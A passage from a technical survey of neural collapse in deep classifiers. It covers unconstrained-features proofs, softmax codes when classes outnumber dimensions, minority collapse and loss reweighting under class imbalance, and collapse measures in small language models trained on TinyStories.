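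The general proof uses the fact that cross-entropy depends on W and H only through their product Z = WH. For a given Z, the smallest penalty that any choice of W and H can achieve is proportional to the sum of Z's singular values. That sum is convex, so the problem in Z has no bad minima. Splitting Z into W and H could introduce some, but if d exceeds K, some direction in feature space is perpendicular to all the weight vectors, and Zhu and colleagues used it to construct the downhill move. They conjectured that the result also holds at d = K. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) addresses that case.

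Gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles, so in the model it ends at a simplex. Zhu and colleagues concluded that collapse comes from the geometry of the loss and not from the choice of algorithm. Consistent with this, ResNet18 collapsed under stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS (a method that also estimates curvature). They also reasoned that if the classifier always ends as a simplex, there is no need to learn it. Fixing it as a simplex from the start and setting d = K cut ResNet18's memory use by over 20% without hurting test accuracy.

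This conclusion does not extend to AdamW, with which Zhao and colleagues found poor alignment. AdamW's decoupled weight decay does not follow the gradient of a penalised loss, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and a run can stop long before it nears the minimum.

### Collapse without a penalty

Mixon and colleagues studied squared error with no penalty. Collapsed solutions bring this loss to zero, but so do many others. For instance, if d is at least Kn, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of features exactly. Since the loss is the same for all these solutions, Mixon and colleagues attributed collapse to the starting point of training.

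They began gradient descent close to zero. Early on, the outputs are tiny and the equations for W and H are nearly linear. One component of the pair grows exponentially while the rest stays bounded. In that component, every feature is proportional to its class's weight vector, and the weight vectors sum to zero. Once W and H consist of this component alone, each eigenvalue γ of $WW^\top$ that starts above zero follows a logistic curve,

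$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = 2\gamma(\sqrt n-\gamma)$$

and levels off at √n. Small eigenvalues start later but finish at the same height. K−1 equal eigenvalues, with weight vectors that sum to zero, make a simplex.

The theorems cover the early phase and the flow within this component. The evidence for the transition between them comes from simulations with three classes, three examples per class and 15 dimensions. In these simulations, smaller starting values brought the final state closer to full collapse. Small starting values can therefore have some of the same effect as the penalty in the other analysis.

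### The central path

Han and colleagues followed the features over time instead, by splitting the squared-error loss into parts. Let $W_{LS}$ be the least-squares classifier, the one Webb and Lowe's formula gives for the current features. With the best bias and no weight decay, the loss is the sum of

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(W_{LS}\Sigma_WW_{LS}^\top), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2K}\Big\|W_{LS}M-\big(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)\Big\|^2, \qquad \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big((W-W_{LS})\Sigma_T(W-W_{LS})^\top\big)$$

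The loss has three parts. The first comes from scatter within classes, the second measures how far the outputs at the class means are from their targets, and the third measures how far the actual classifier is from the least-squares one.

The third part became negligible early in training in networks from three families on five datasets. Han and colleagues therefore idealised training as a *central path*, along which the classifier is always the least-squares one and only the features move.

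The second part shrank fastest. They take this to mean that the network first spreads its class means into a simplex and then compresses the classes. The loss split alone does not support the claim about the simplex. If the noise-to-signal ratio r is equal in every direction, the second part is exactly r times the first, whatever shape the class means form. In the three-class example of earlier sections, r is 0.05 and the two parts are 0.0151 and 0.0008. The second part is zero for three fully collapsed classes at the corners of any triangle.

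The simplex comes out of the dynamics. The least-squares classifier's predictions do not change under an invertible linear map of the features, so Han and colleagues multiplied the features by $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$, which makes the within-class scatter equal to 1 in every direction. The class means become the signal-to-noise matrix $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}M$, with K−1 non-zero singular values $\omega_j$. Large values mean well-separated classes. In terms of these values, the loss on the central path is

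$$\frac12\sum_j\frac{1}{K+\omega_j^2}$$

which is the best linear probe's loss from the section on other measures, rewritten. Gradient flow then moves each singular value at a speed proportional to

$$\frac{\omega_j}{(K+\omega_j^2)^2}$$

Integrating this gives the closed form that Han and colleagues report, in which a sum of terms in $\log\omega_j$, $\omega_j^2$ and $\omega_j^4$ grows linearly with time. Once a singular value is large, its growth rate falls as the inverse cube of its size, so larger singular values grow more slowly than smaller ones. They all grow without limit, in proportion to the fourth root of time, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest tends to 1. When the singular values are equal, the class means form a simplex, and unlimited growth makes the scatter negligible relative to the class means.

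The NC1 score of the rescaled features is the sum of the $1/\omega_j^2$, so it falls as one over the square root of time. A tenfold drop requires a hundredfold increase in elapsed time. Over a run of a few hundred epochs, a decline this slow is hard to tell from levelling off.

The derivation assumes that the features are free variables, there is no weight decay, the classifier is optimal at every moment, the global mean is zero, and the features are continually rescaled so that their within-class scatter is equal in all directions. The rescaling is the assumption furthest from practice. Batch normalisation also rescales features, but one coordinate at a time and without regard to class. The theorem shows that the rescaled class means form a simplex. The original class means do so only if the original features also have equal scatter in all directions.

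### What the model leaves out

The unconstrained features model does not include the input images, so its best solution is the same for handwritten digits and ImageNet, and for correct and random labels. Zhu and colleagues did find that large networks trained on random labels collapse. Among fully connected networks of different widths, the wider ones fitted the random labels better and collapsed further, as expected if width makes the features nearly unconstrained. But the model does not explain why ImageNet networks ended with a far higher NC1 score than MNIST networks in the 2020 experiments.

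The other weakness is that only the feature penalty removes scatter outside the class-mean subspace. Xu and Liu proved that without this penalty, such scatter does not increase the loss. A real network has no feature penalty, and weight decay limits its features only indirectly, so the model may predict a collapse that ordinary training need not complete.

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* reintroduces the data by adding a penalty for moving the features away from a given starting set, such as the output of an earlier layer. If the starting features vary within classes, some of that variation remains at the optimum, as it does in practice. The analysis proves that optimisation reduces within-class variability relative to the starting features, but it assumes that the final features stay close to them.

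*Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* studies very wide, shallow networks with real inputs. A fixed kernel (a formula for the inner product of two features) can describe the features of these networks. For Gaussian data, the kernel for training with a small learning rate gave features no more collapsed than the kernel of the untrained network. Collapse therefore seems to require features that adapt to the data. A kernel that does adapt gave lower within-class variability, though it did not always follow the trends of the actual network.

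Kothapalli also reviews local elasticity, which uses stochastic differential equations to describe how training on one example moves the features of similar examples. The approach takes the data into account and tracks how the classes separate over time, but researchers have used it less than the others.

### Proofs for whole networks

In *Wide neural networks trained with weight decay provably exhibit neural collapse*, Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025) analyse a network trained by gradient descent with weight decay, rather than treating the features as free variables. They assume that the network has a very wide first layer and ends in at least two linear layers.

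The two linear layers supply what the feature penalty supplied before. Write the features as H = VX, where V is the weight matrix of the second-to-last layer and X is its input. When training has settled, the gradients for W and V are both zero. Multiplying the first equation by $W^\top$ and the second by $V^\top$ and subtracting leaves

$$W^\top W = VV^\top$$

so every feature lies in the span of the weight vectors. Scatter perpendicular to all of them, which costs nothing in a model that penalises only the classifier, cannot survive here because V would have to produce it and weight decay shrinks V. If the network also fits every label exactly, two examples of one class have the same outputs WH. Since W loses no information about vectors in its own span, the two features must be identical.

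In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and so does the collapse. To establish the geometry of the class means, the proof also requires the input to the linear layers to have singular values of comparable size. Jacot and colleagues showed that this condition holds for solutions that are nearly optimal or that remain stable under a large learning rate. The class means are then perpendicular to each other, and they form a simplex once we subtract the global mean.

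Súkeník and colleagues (2025) studied modern architectures in *Neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularized resnets and transformers*. Alqithami summarises the result as approximate collapse at the global optima of particular regularised models with layer normalisation, which rescales each example's features separately. The approximation improves with depth. Koromilas and colleagues describe the proof as reducing end-to-end training to an equivalent unconstrained features model, and this is that model's strongest justification so far. The theorem describes the best solutions but does not show that training reaches them. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) examines how depth can also change which arrangement of class means is best.

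*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the training process itself, without weight decay, but only for networks with a single hidden layer and orthogonally separable data. Data is orthogonally separable when the inner product of any two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and zero or negative otherwise, which is rarely true of photographs.

| Work | Where the features come from | What limits their size | What it proves |
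|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Free variables | Penalty on features, weights and bias | Every minimum is a simplex |
| Mixon and colleagues | Free variables | Small starting values | Growth towards collapse, in simplified stages |
| Han and colleagues | Free variables | Continual rescaling | Collapse over time on the central path |
| Jacot and colleagues | A wide network ending in linear layers | Weight decay | Approximate collapse under gradient descent |
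| Súkeník and colleagues | Deep residual networks and transformers | Weight penalty | Approximate collapse at the best solutions |

### Fixing the lengths

If a simplex is the best solution, training with cross-entropy should come closer to it than it often does. Koromilas and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of features and weight vectors, which are free to change during training. In the opening section's example, doubling W lowered the loss without changing any angle. It also shrank the gap between the predicted probability and 1, which scales the gradient, from 0.21 to 0.035. An optimiser can therefore remove most of the loss by increasing lengths, which leaves little gradient to improve the angles. Penalising only the classifier makes the problem worse, because the network can shrink W and lengthen the features to match, lowering the penalty without raising the cross-entropy.

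Penalising features, weights and biases together closes this escape, but it adds several settings to tune. Koromilas and colleagues instead scaled every feature and weight vector to length 1 and removed the bias, which places both on a sphere. An existing loss called NormFace does this:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_{k,i},w_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(h_{k,i},w_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by changing the angles. With ten classes and τ = 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 0.00013, and only the simplex achieves it.

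Koromilas and colleagues introduced two losses, NTCE and NONL. NormFace compares each image with K class vectors, whereas NTCE compares each class vector with all the images in the batch. A batch usually has many more than K images, so NTCE has more examples to push apart. However, its denominator includes other images of the same class, so it also pushes them away from their own class vector. NONL leaves those images out. The researchers proved that every global minimum of each of the three losses is collapsed, assuming free features, equal class sizes and d ≥ K.

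ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 500. The table gives three measures of collapse on the CIFAR-100 training images and the test accuracy on both datasets. The effective rank of the class means should be 99 for a simplex, and the two distances should be 0.

| Loss | Effective rank of class means | Feature to its class's weight vector | Between features of one class | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
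|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| Classifier fixed as a simplex | 94.8 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| NormFace | 96.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| NTCE | 99.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| NONL | 99.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 73.6% | 76.5% |

The losses on the sphere came much closer to collapse. Most of this improvement came with NormFace, which supports the explanation in terms of length. The two new losses mainly made the class means more evenly spaced. Fixing the classifier as a simplex spread the class means but left the features within each class well apart, so the direction of the weight vectors was not the main obstacle to collapse. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 percentage points.

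Collapse also came sooner with the three losses, which on CIFAR-100 matched cross-entropy's final values on four of five measures in under 7.5% of the training cross-entropy had needed. One of the four, the within-class effective rank, already matched at the first evaluation, but it is a poor test of NC1. The fifth, the effective rank of the weight vectors, took between 35% and 74%. Reaching 95% of the ideal took longer. The distance between features of one class reached that level only after 79.4% of the full run for all three losses, which suggests that the falling learning rate determined the timing more than the choice of loss did.

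The comparison does not show that cross-entropy cannot collapse. Ordinary weight decay penalises longer features indirectly, because they usually require larger weights in the earlier layers. Koromilas and colleagues used a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, a fifth of the value in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and trained on random crops, which add scatter. On CIFAR, they also picked the best of eleven temperatures for each loss, but plain cross-entropy has no temperature to tune. The new losses need large batches to supply enough images to compare with each class vector.

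## More classes than dimensions, and classes of unequal size

Zhu and colleagues' proof that training ends at a simplex assumes more feature dimensions than classes and the same number of examples in every class. Many classifiers break one or both assumptions. A face-recognition system may have 10,000 identities and 512 feature dimensions, and in a language model every token in the vocabulary is a class. Wildlife photo collections often have hundreds of pictures of one species for every picture of another. In these cases the features of each class can still gather at a single point, but these points no longer form a simplex.

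### Softmax codes and the one-vs-rest distance

Jiang and colleagues worked out what replaces the simplex when K exceeds d+1. They used the same set-up as the NormFace loss (features and weight vectors on the unit sphere, no bias, a temperature τ), which is common in face recognition. The loss on an example of class k with feature h is then

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\big(-\langle w_k-w_j,\,h\rangle/\tau\big)\Big)$$

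As τ approaches zero, an example's loss depends almost entirely on the smallest of its gaps $\langle w_k-w_j,h\rangle$, and the average loss depends almost entirely on the example with the smallest gap. Minimising cross-entropy then amounts to making the smallest gap in the training set as large as possible.

For fixed weight vectors, the best gap available to class k is a distance:

$$\max_{\|h\|=1}\;\min_{j\neq k}\,\langle w_k-w_j,\,h\rangle = \mathrm{dist}\big(w_k,\ \mathrm{conv}\{w_j: j\neq k\}\big)$$

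Here conv is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the other weight vectors. The one-vs-rest distance of an arrangement is the smallest of these K distances. A softmax code is an arrangement of K points on the sphere that maximizes the one-vs-rest distance.

With four classes in the plane, the weight vectors can sit at the corners of a square, at angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The hull of the last three is a triangle whose longest side passes through the origin, so the vector at 0° is at distance 1 from it. By symmetry the same is true of the other vectors, so the one-vs-rest distance is 1. Every other arrangement of four points on the unit circle gives a smaller distance. For example, vectors at 0°, 60°, 180° and 240° form a rectangle, and each lies only 0.87 from the hull of the others.

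The best feature for a class points from the nearest point of the hull towards the class's weight vector. In the square, the nearest point is the origin, so the feature equals the weight vector. In the rectangle, the best feature for the class at 0° lies at −30°. A feature at 0° would have a gap of only 0.5, because the weight vector at 60° is close.

### The Tammes problem and hyperspherical uniformity

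If every feature equals its class's weight vector, as self-duality (NC3) requires on the sphere, the gap between classes k and j is $1-\langle w_k,w_j\rangle$, which is half the squared distance between the two vectors. The task is then to place K points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. This is the Tammes problem, which mathematicians have solved only for certain pairs of K and d.

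The Tammes problem measures a point's distance to its nearest neighbour, while a softmax code measures its distance to the convex hull of all the other points. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the two problems always have the same solutions. They proved that, when neither problem has a rattler, self-duality holds for every optimal solution exactly when the two sets of solutions coincide. A rattler is a point whose distance exceeds the minimum over all the points. A class at a rattler need not collapse, because its features can move slightly without reducing that minimum.

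Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, proved that for K from d+2 to 2d, the softmax codes are exactly the Tammes solutions, the arrangements whose largest pairwise cosine is 0. They also proved that every feature equals its weight vector in these cases. The table combines their results with those of Jiang and colleagues. Every row assumes free features, vectors on the sphere and a temperature that tends to zero.

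| Classes | Softmax code | One-vs-rest distance | Collapse onto the weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K ≤ d+1 | Simplex | K/(K−1) | Proved |
| d+2 ≤ K ≤ 2d | Any arrangement with largest cosine 0 | 1 | Proved |
| d = 2, any K ≥ 3 | Regular polygon with K corners | 1 − cos(2π/K) | Proved |
| K > 2d, d ≥ 3 | Unknown in general | Below 1 | Proved only if there are no rattlers and the codes solve the Tammes problem |

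The third column shows that a moderate shortage of dimensions reduces the distance only slightly. For a hundred classes, the distance is 1.01 in 99 dimensions and exactly 1 in 50, but 0.002 in two.

In 2023 Liu and colleagues proposed a looser idea, hyperspherical uniformity, in which features and weight vectors spread evenly over the sphere when classes outnumber dimensions. They measured evenness with a chosen kernel function. Lu and Steinerberger had already proved that cross-entropy leads to a uniform spread on the sphere when d stays fixed and K grows without limit. But with few classes, a softmax code need not be even. For example, five points in three dimensions can occupy five of the six corners of an octahedron, which leaves one side of the sphere empty, and the one-vs-rest distance is still 1.

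Among such codes, cross-entropy at any positive temperature τ is lowest when the five points form an equilateral triangle around the equator plus the two poles. Six points in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite points perpendicular to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. Alcala and colleagues proved that the first arrangement gives the lower loss at low temperatures and the second at high ones. At low temperatures the loss depends mainly on how many pairs of classes are at the closest angle, 90°, and the first arrangement has eight such pairs while the second has nine. Evaluating their formula puts the switch slightly above τ = 0.5, much higher than the temperatures of 0.02 to 0.1 that Jiang and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The comparison covers only softmax codes, and it is still an open question which arrangement minimises the loss overall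 at a positive temperature.

Gao and colleagues replaced the spherical constraint with penalties on the lengths of features and weights. They proved that, as the penalties vanish and the vectors grow, gradient descent with suitably chosen settings approaches the Tammes solution, the arrangement that minimises the largest cosine between any two vectors. They call this arrangement a Grassmannian frame, but they define that term using the absolute value of the cosine. By that definition, four vectors in the plane should lie along lines 45° apart, whereas their theorem has them pointing to the corners of a square.

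Penalties of ordinary size produce a less regular geometry. Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet18 with two feature dimensions on 30 classes of CIFAR-100. With weight decay, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven spacing, and each weight vector matched its class mean in direction but not in length. With the sphere constraint, the lengths were equal and the spacing was even. They saw the same contrast when they optimised the features directly, without a network, so the limits of the network do not explain it.

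### Generalized neural collapse in trained networks

Jiang and colleagues define generalized neural collapse as the combination of variability collapse, weight vectors that form a softmax code, and self-duality. They tested it by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with the feature dimension cut to 10. At small temperatures, the NC1 score and the misalignment between weight vectors and class means fell towards zero, and the one-vs-rest distance approached the best value found by numerical search. Higher temperatures gave a smaller one-vs-rest distance and lower test accuracy. They saw the same pattern in two other network designs, on a 200-class set of small photographs with d = 10, and on 500,000 face images of 10,000 people with d = 512.

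They also derived bounds on the best one-vs-rest distance, which imply that the dimension needed for a given separation grows only logarithmically with K. The bounds are loose. For a hundred classes in ten dimensions, they place the distance between 0.17 and 1.50, while the theorem of Alcala and colleagues already places it below 1. The experimental support is better. When they varied the feature dimension of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy closely followed the curve of the best achievable distance.

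In a simplex, it makes no difference which class occupies which vertex, because a rotation or reflection can exchange any two. In a softmax code the assignment can matter, because some classes are neighbours and others are not. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two feature dimensions on cars, trucks, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The four weight vectors formed a square, with cats and dogs at adjacent corners in all five runs. The researchers then fixed the weight vectors before training, once for each of the three possible assignments. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% with the other two assignments. With deer and horses added, placing similar animals and vehicles far apart gave 86.37%, while two other arrangements gave 91.60% and 91.95%.

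Two-dimensional features exaggerate the importance of neighbours, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to wider networks. Fixing the classifier before training is harmless when the classifier is a simplex, but the gaps show that it can be risky otherwise. Jiang and colleagues avoided choosing which class gets which weight vector by setting each class's vector to a running average of its features. On CIFAR-100 with 20 feature dimensions, this matched the accuracy of a learned classifier.

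### Depth can also remove the simplex

A softmax code can also arise without a shortage of dimensions. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* extends the unconstrained features model by placing L weight matrices after the free features instead of one, with no nonlinearity between them. Training uses cross-entropy without weight decay, and d is at least K, so a simplex fits.

Without weight decay the weights grow without bound, so what matters is their direction. Gradient descent with very small steps tends towards max-margin solutions, as it does for a classifier on fixed features, but here the solution minimises the total squared size of the features and all L weight matrices. For L = 1 the simplex is the only minimum. The paper proves that the simplex is no longer the best solution when L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or when L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4. It remains a local minimum, so training can end there or elsewhere.

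The reason is that a matrix of fixed size passes on more of its input when it has fewer directions to serve. Take four classes and suppose that the feature matrix and the L weight matrices all have Frobenius norm 1. A tetrahedron uses three directions, so each matrix has three singular values of 1/√3. A square uses two, with singular values of 1/√2. Multiplying the matrices and reading off the smallest gap between a correct and a wrong score gives:

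| Weight matrices after the features | Gap for the tetrahedron | Gap for the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The tetrahedron has wider angles, but its scores shrink faster with each multiplication. The square overtakes it at L = 3, in agreement with the theorem for four classes. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution is a regular polygon with K corners in a plane, the same arrangement a two-dimensional feature space would impose. The theorem applies only to solutions whose classes have already collapsed and whose features have equal lengths.

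Depth also changes the path of training. Let $a_i$ be the singular values of the matrix of scores. For a special starting point, and while the scores are small, each follows approximately

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i^{\,2L/(L+1)}\,(1-a_i)$$

With L = 1 the exponent is 1, and the factor in brackets slowly evens out the singular values. With L = 3 the exponent is 1.5, so a value twice as large grows nearly three times as fast, and early differences widen. Large, randomly initialized networks counteract this. The paper proves that as width grows and the starting weights shrink, the scores first move in the direction of a simplex, with all the singular values growing almost equally.

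Experiments with real images agreed with both predictions. The paper added fully connected ReLU layers to the end of a ResNet-20 and trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a single layer, the effective rank of the average scores was about K−1 = 9, as for a simplex. It fell with more layers and generally rose with wider ones, though depth had a weaker effect on CIFAR-10. Across 45 MNIST networks, lower effective rank tended to go with worse results on test images.

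The simplex is therefore the expected end state for a network with one linear classifier on flexible features, but it is less certain for a network that ends in several fully connected layers. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* suggests that residual connections may explain why the simplex is so common in practice, since most of the 2020 networks had them and VGG, which does not, was furthest from collapse. Súkeník and colleagues' theorem for regularised residual networks is consistent with this, though nobody has isolated the effect of the connections. An NC1 score alone would not show whether a network had reached the simplex or some other arrangement of class means.

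### Minority collapse

Unequal class sizes change the arrangement even when there are plenty of dimensions. Fang, He and colleagues studied this effect in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), using their version of the unconstrained features model. When there are two class sizes and the ratio between them is large enough, the weight vectors of all the rare classes merge into one. They named this minority collapse and predicted it from the model before confirming it in experiments. Their proof covers the limit as the ratio tends to infinity. Hong and Ling later found the exact finite ratio at which the vectors merge.

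A short calculation in the penalised model of Zhu and colleagues shows why the rare classes merge completely instead of just drawing closer. Take two rare classes with $n_B$ examples each, out of N examples in total, and suppose that their weight vectors coincide and so do their features. Now separate the weight vectors by ±δ and the features by ±ε along a new direction, perpendicular to every other vector. The scores of the common classes' examples do not change. Each rare example's loss falls by about δε, so the average loss falls by $2n_B\delta\varepsilon/N$, while the penalties rise by $\lambda_W\delta^2 + \lambda_H n_B\varepsilon^2$. Some choice of δ and ε lowers the objective only if

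$$n_B > N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H$$

With the penalties from the previous section's example (0.01 and 0.00001) and 50,000 training examples, rare classes with fewer than 250 examples stay merged. Adding examples of the common classes raises this threshold, because each rare example then counts for less in the average loss. When all classes are the same size, the same condition determines whether the whole solution shrinks to zero.

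A classifier with identical weight vectors for two classes cannot tell them apart, and its bias can only make it favor the same class for every input. Minority collapse can still occur with a very low NC1 score if the class means of the rare classes also coincide, as two class means did in the last row of the flattened-triangle table.

*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which some classes have a weight vector but no training examples. At the minimum of the loss, the classes with examples form a simplex, and all the empty classes share one weight vector perpendicular to it. Examples of other classes only push an empty class's vector away, and they push every empty class's vector in the same way.

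### The simplex-encoded-label geometry

Li and colleagues summarise earlier work in which, below the merging threshold, features still collapse to their class means, but the lengths and directions of the class means and weight vectors depend on the class sizes. *Imbalance Trouble* gives the best-known description of this arrangement, the simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI) geometry, for cross-entropy with vanishing penalties.

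In SELI, every example scores 1 − 1/K for its own class and −1/K for every other, up to scale, whatever the class sizes. The K × N matrix of these scores is the product of W and the feature matrix H. The geometry follows from the score matrix's singular value decomposition, with W and H each taking the square root of every singular value. The non-zero singular values are all equal when the classes are the same size, which gives a simplex, but unequal class sizes make them differ, so the vectors are no longer regular.

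For three classes with sizes in the ratio 100:1:1, the decomposition gives these angles:

| Angle | Equal classes | Sizes 100:1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two rare classes' weight vectors | 120° | 62° |
| Between the common class's weight vector and a rare one | 120° | 149° |
| Between the two rare classes' features | 120° | 157° |
| Between a rare class's feature and its own weight vector | 0° | 47° |

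The rare classes' weight vectors move closer together while their features move apart, so NC2 and NC3 both fail even though every class has collapsed to a point. As the ratio grows, the angle between the two weight vectors approaches zero but never reaches it. This is consistent with the threshold above, which vanishes along with the penalties.

### Reweighting the loss

Averaging the loss within each class and then over classes restores the simplex. Li and colleagues proved this for free features on the sphere whenever d is at least K−1 and every class has at least one example. This averaging gives every class equal weight, as in a balanced dataset. They conclude that weighting each example by $1/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the size of its class, is the best rebalancing method for producing neural collapse.

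In practice, that weighting can do more harm than good. In *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared nine loss functions on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, in which class sizes fall steadily from the most common class to the rarest. They trained ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and averaged the results over three random starts. The table gives test accuracy for five of the nine losses, by the ratio of largest to smallest class size.

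| Loss | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Weights $1/n_k$ | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Weights $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Two-component reweighting, the best earlier method | 50.2% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 52.6% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

At a ratio of 200, the theoretically optimal weighting scored more than eleven points below plain cross-entropy. The theorem concerns the training loss, and a simplex built on a handful of pictures per class gives little information about new pictures of that class. Scale may also contribute, because Wang and colleagues' version of the $1/n_k$ loss equals the class-averaged loss multiplied by K/N, which makes it much smaller relative to weight decay.

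Their own method is based on the fact that every class has the same average loss under neural collapse. They proved that the network cannot converge to a simplex if the class losses stay unequal throughout training. After an initial phase of ordinary training, the method weights each class in a batch by $\bar L/L_k$, where $L_k$ is the class's average loss and $\bar L$ is the mean of these losses over the classes in the batch. It then multiplies this weight by a factor that shrinks as the class appears in more batches. At a ratio of 100, the batch weights alone reached 46.7% and the frequency factor alone reached 45.4%.

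Wang and colleagues plotted the NC1, NC2 and NC3 scores for each loss during training at the ratio of 100. Most of the reweighting methods, including theirs, ended with a fairly low NC1 score, which agrees with the theory that classes collapse regardless of size. Their method ended with the lowest NC2 and NC3 scores. They computed the NC2 score from the classifier's weight vectors rather than the class means, so it directly tests for the crowding of rare classes that minority collapse produces.

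The argument for the method is weaker than these results. Equal class losses are necessary for a simplex but not sufficient. In the 100:1:1 example, every class has the same loss, yet the rare classes' weight vectors are 62° apart. The batch weights make the weighted losses equal by construction, since a class with twice the average loss gets half the weight. This does nothing to lower that class's own loss.

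Most of the difficulty of classifying rare classes also remains with better geometry. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the method raised overall accuracy from 44.1% to 46.4%, but its accuracy was 66.8% on the classes with the most training images and 8.3% on those with the fewest.

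## Language models

Language models combine both departures from the classical setting, because they have far more classes than dimensions and very unequal class sizes. They also differ from it in two new ways, because their labels are ambiguous and their training is short.

A language model reads a stretch of text, called the context, and predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. This is classification with the context as input and one class per vocabulary token. The last linear layer, called the unembedding, often has no bias. The correct label is the next token in the training text, so a page of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand labelled examples. The class mean of "dog" is the average feature of all the contexts followed by "dog".

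### Why the classical conditions fail

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears, none of which next-token prediction meets: at most d+1 classes, equal class sizes, unambiguous labels and training past zero error.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, many times their feature dimensions. Their class means therefore cannot form a simplex, and a softmax code is the most spread-out arrangement available. Token frequencies are also very uneven. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with about 1,500 words a child might use. Even in this simple text, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.

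The most direct obstacle to variability collapse in language models is that the same context can be followed by different tokens. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in only three quarters of those. The network computes the same feature vector after this phrase every time, so that vector belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other tokens that can come next. If every class collapsed to its mean, these classes would all have the same mean and the classifier could not distinguish them. Zero error is also impossible, because a network that always predicts the comma here is wrong a quarter of the time. The terminal phase of training therefore never begins, and developers usually stop after a few epochs anyway.

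### Models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan trained transformers of 30 sizes on 469 million tokens of TinyStories, which contains 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had feature dimensions from 64 to 1,024, 1 to 12 layers, and 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained each size for 1, 3 and 10 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. Each distinct token is a class, so even the widest models had about 29 classes per dimension.

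Wu and Papyan then compared each measure of collapse with the loss on unseen stories. *Linguistic Collapse* reports R² for four of the measures in its main comparison, which covers 230 models of different sizes. R² is the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit on the measure explains. Because size could drive both collapse and loss, Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one model, with two layers and 768 dimensions, that differed only in the order of the training data.

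| Measure | Change as models grew | R², 230 models | R², 21 copies | p-value, 21 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Improved | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improved | – | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Worsened | – | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread of class means on the sphere | Improved | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weight vectors with class means | No clear trend | – | 0.32 | 0.006 |
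| Similar alignment for every class | Improved with width | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Improved | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Variability fell more with width than with depth, and strong weight decay also helped reduce it. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but centring keeps this average near zero whenever the means have similar lengths. The spread of the cosines is more informative, and it grew, which suggests that the overlap became concentrated in some pairs of tokens. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule improved from a low base, but even the best models chose the same token as the rule only about three times in ten.

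The link between variability collapse and loss is much weaker among the 21 copies than across the 230 models. A p-value of 0.0485 is also weak evidence when there are seven tests, though the results for even spread, alignment and agreement would survive a correction. Similar alignment for every class tracks the loss across model sizes but not within one size, while direct alignment does the reverse. Wu and Papyan caution that the 21 copies were small and trained for a single epoch, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

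### A measure that depends on feature scale

The variability column rests on a modified CDNV. For each pair of tokens, Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance between the class means twice instead of once:

$$\frac{s_j^2+s_k^2}{2\,\|\mu_j-\mu_k\|^4}$$

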